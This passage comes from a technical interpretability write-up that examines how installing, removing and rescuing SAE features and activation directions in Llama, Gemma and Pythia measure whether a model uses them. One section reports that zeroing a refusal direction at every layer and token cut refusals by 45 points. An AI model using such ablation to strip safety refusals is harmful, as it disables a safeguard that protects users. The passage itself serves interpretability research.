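For example, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 299 of 400 questions about unknown entities and on 120 of 400 matched questions about known ones, a difference of 179. Installing the value of a known–unknown direction raised abstentions on the known-entity questions from 120 to 280, so $\rho_{\text{install}}$ is 160/179, or 0.89. Removing the direction lowered abstentions on the unknown-entity questions only from 299 to 287, which gives 12/179, or 0.07. An edit at an earlier layer lowered them from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction then raised them to 262, so the fraction rescued is 13/50, or 0.26.

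Che and Li computed this direction as a difference of averages, and did the same in Gemma, to see whether weak results for the SAE features came from the SAE or from the concept. They also tested a set of 147 SAE features that an earlier study had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. For this set, the behaviour is the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb after phrases like "The nurse" and "The nurses". The table gives fractions with 95% intervals.

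| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement set, Pythia | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | Not run |
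| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | Not run |

The agreement set passed every test on nouns that the earlier study had not used to choose the features. Random sets of 147 features that fire as often as the agreement features changed the logit difference by at most 0.65, compared with a natural contrast of 7.32. Edits to the agreement set were only about twice as large as edits to the random sets, so their size can't explain the result.

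It is less useful as a benchmark for the entity features because the agreement edits cover 147 features at six layers, while each entity edit covers one feature at one layer. The outcome measures also differ, and a logit difference registers small shifts that a count of abstentions can miss.

The Gemma direction is a fairer comparison for the unknown-entity feature, because both edits used the same layer, token and 148 pairs of questions. Removing the direction eliminated 61% of the contrast, while removing the feature eliminated 7%. So abstention depends on information about familiarity at that site, but this one SAE feature seems to carry little of it. Installing a natural value also changed the feature much less than the published steering did, by 4.6 units on average compared with about 113.

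### How installation and removal can disagree

The OR and AND gates that Heimersheim and Nanda describe would produce opposite asymmetries like those of the Llama and Gemma directions. Suppose two components are both 1 on A and 0 on B, and the experimenter installs, removes or rescues only one of them. In the rescue test, the earlier edit sets both to 0.

| How the behaviour depends on the two | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
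|---|---|---|---|
| OR (the larger value) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND (the smaller value) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive (half the sum) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removal misses a component of an OR gate and rescue misses a component of an AND gate, so Che and Li measure a component's use by the larger of the two effects, which is 1 for both gates.

Rescue gives the same results as installation in every row, because both write A's value into a run where the other component is off. A high rescue score shows that the feature can carry the effect of the earlier edit. But rescue is more like a second test of sufficiency than its label as a test of use suggests.

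In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) turn this reasoning into a method for finding circuits. They prove that removal finds all the connections in AND and additive gates but not in OR gates, and that restoration finds all those in OR and additive gates but not in AND gates. When both are run, the connections that only removal finds therefore belong to AND gates, those that only restoration finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find are additive.

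Most methods for finding circuits use only removal, so they tend to miss backups. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, OR gates typically linked several backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often linked different functions that the task needs. The sorting requires the two tests to be about equally strict, because otherwise an additive connection may pass only one of them and look like part of a gate.

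The Gemma direction fits an AND gate fairly well, since removal is substantial and both installation and rescue are weak. A similar pattern appeared in Qwen3-VL, where removing a direction cut accuracy sharply but adding or amplifying it did almost nothing. In Llama, the high installation and low removal fit an OR gate, but the measured rescue of 0.26 does not, because a simple OR gate would give a value close to 1. The earlier edit may have damaged something else that abstention requires and that restoring the direction would not repair.

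A simpler explanation doesn't require gates. Suppose two signals each add 1 on A and 0 on B, and the model abstains when their sum reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1, either signal is enough, and the count of abstentions behaves like an OR gate. If the threshold is 2, both signals are needed, and the count behaves like an AND gate. The opposite results in Llama and Gemma could therefore come from different thresholds for abstaining, even if both models combine the signals in the same way. Measuring the log-odds of abstaining would help distinguish these explanations.

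### Compensation by later layers

Removal can also have a small effect because later layers compensate for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, or what the layer's output itself adds to the logit of the most likely next token. They then replaced that output with values from other prompts and measured the total change in the logit.

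McGrath and colleagues found that the total change from an ablation was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and the rest came from late MLP layers that normally push the top token's logit down and did so less after the ablation. The researchers warn that a weak effect from ablation is not good evidence that a component is unimportant.

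Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded what the ablation had removed.

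Some of this repair requires no response from any later head or MLP layer. Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges every other contribution. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect, normalisation alone gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D.$$

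If the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

The form of the ablation affects how much normalisation compensates for it. Researchers ablated one head in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. The researchers suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed during the edit.

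Che and Li mention compensation as a possible reason for Llama's removal score of 0.07, but it probably isn't enough to explain the score on its own. Even if later layers had offset 70% of the effect, the score without compensation would be about 0.22, still far below the 0.89 for installation. This estimate is rough because the 70% figure concerns logits and whole attention layers.

Layers also counteract each other when nobody edits the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's output in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. They then scaled one layer's contribution, as the next layer received it, by factors from 0 to 2. The larger the contribution, the more the next layer opposed it. When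 they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer's output could instead point partly in the same direction as the missing contribution, mostly in early layers. Such a response would weaken the effects of both amplification and removal.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why steering often needs values far above a feature's natural maximum, but they did not test it with steering. This explanation also doesn't easily account for weak installation, because the same value on A passes through the same next layer and the behaviour still appears. The next layer would have to respond differently to the value on B, for example by rejecting a signal that the entity is unknown when the prompt contains a familiar name. They propose that layers do reject unsuitable features in roughly this way, but did not test that either.

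### Two ways to write the same values

For the agreement set, Che and Li used two rules to write the same requested values into the model. The decoder update works like a clamp on each feature, so encoding the result again doesn't return exactly the requested values. The encoder-constrained update searches for a change to the residual stream that makes the encoder return them almost exactly.

| Rule | Installation | Removal | Rescue | Average logit error after installation |
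|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder update | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.877 | 0.60 |
| Encoder-constrained update | 0.799 | 0.981 | 0.560 | 1.48 |

The encoder-constrained update matches the feature values far more closely but reproduces the behaviour less well. Che and Li point out that later layers take the residual stream as input, not the encoder's output, and the two rules change the stream differently. An exact match in the encoder therefore does not guarantee that the rest of the model receives the natural signal.

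Someone who tested only removal would have concluded that the update rule hardly matters, because the difference in removal is small enough to be chance. Counting only how often the model preferred the right verb after installation would have led to the same conclusion, since the decoder update produced the right preference on 229 of 232 pairs and the other update on 230.

The entity features needed their own correction. Adding one unit of the unknown-entity feature's decoder vector raised the encoder's reading by only about 0.28, so to reach a requested value, Che and Li added about 3.5 times as much of the vector as a plain decoder update would. The weak results for this feature therefore can't be due to too small an edit. But the table of results compares edits made by different rules, and that difference could explain part of the gap between the entity features and the agreement set.

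### One token or every layer

The number of places an experimenter edits can matter much more than the replacement value. Che and Li removed the same refusal direction in three ways and measured refusals on the same 100 prompts.

| Edit | Where | Change in refusals, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Set to the average for answered prompts | One layer, one token | −6 (−11 to −2) |
| Set to zero | One layer, one token | −5 (−10 to −1) |
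| Set to zero | Every layer and token | −45 (−55 to −35) |

Using zero instead of the average changed the result by one point, while extending the edit to every layer and token changed it by 40 points. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra layers from the effect of the extra tokens.

Most of the published steering effect seems to depend on editing the tokens after the name. Raising the unknown-entity feature to the same level added 12 points when the edit covered only the name's last token, and 46 points when it continued to the end of the prompt. The two experiments used different questions, but the questions came from the same pool and the baselines were only 4 points apart. The test at a natural value covered only the name's last token, so the effect of using natural values from there to the end of the prompt is unknown.

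Narrow and broad removals suit different aims. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) ablates one layer's direction per run, at every token, to find where refusal depends on it. Jalal-Kamali removed one direction at all 80 layers, which tests whether a behaviour can survive without it.

### Whether successful steering is evidence of use

Che and Li conclude that steering tests whether a feature can control the output, not whether the model normally uses it. Their reasoning is sound because a vector twice as long as the residual stream can change the output through any later computation that responds to its direction, including dormant pathways. The difference also appears in their results, where steering the unknown-entity feature raised abstention by 46 points, but the feature's natural values accounted for only about an eighth of the natural contrast.

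The results are much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use this feature. The interval for removal extends to 0.29, so the feature could account for more than a quarter of the contrast. The edit covered only one token at one layer. If other features compensate when this one is removed, removal would have little effect and rescue would be the more informative test, but the researchers did not run rescue on either entity feature. They therefore report 0.07 only as a lower bound on the feature's use.

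Ferrando and colleagues also ran a broader removal test, which the audit did not repeat. They projected the unknown-entity direction out of every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that no component could write along it. The edited model declined far fewer questions about unknown entities. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

This result is compatible with the audit's 0.07, given how much the effect of removing the refusal direction grew when it was removed everywhere. The usual objections to projecting out a direction also apply, because zero may not be the direction's usual value for a known entity. Ferrando and colleagues compared steering with ten random features, but that comparison doesn't control for the projection. Repeating the projection with random directions, and with the known-entity average in place of zero, would be a better test of whether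 the model uses the direction than more steering.

*Many Are My Names* gives redundancy among features as a reason to steer rather than ablate. This redundancy is a problem for the audit's single-feature tests, but it is a better reason to remove the redundant features together, as in the agreement set or the erasure of whole subspaces, than to steer.

The audit covers only a few features, for entity familiarity, refusal and verb agreement, in three models of at most 8 billion parameters, so it can't show how often published features can steer a behaviour without being important to it. Che and Li also acknowledge that setting features to natural values can still produce an unnatural activation.
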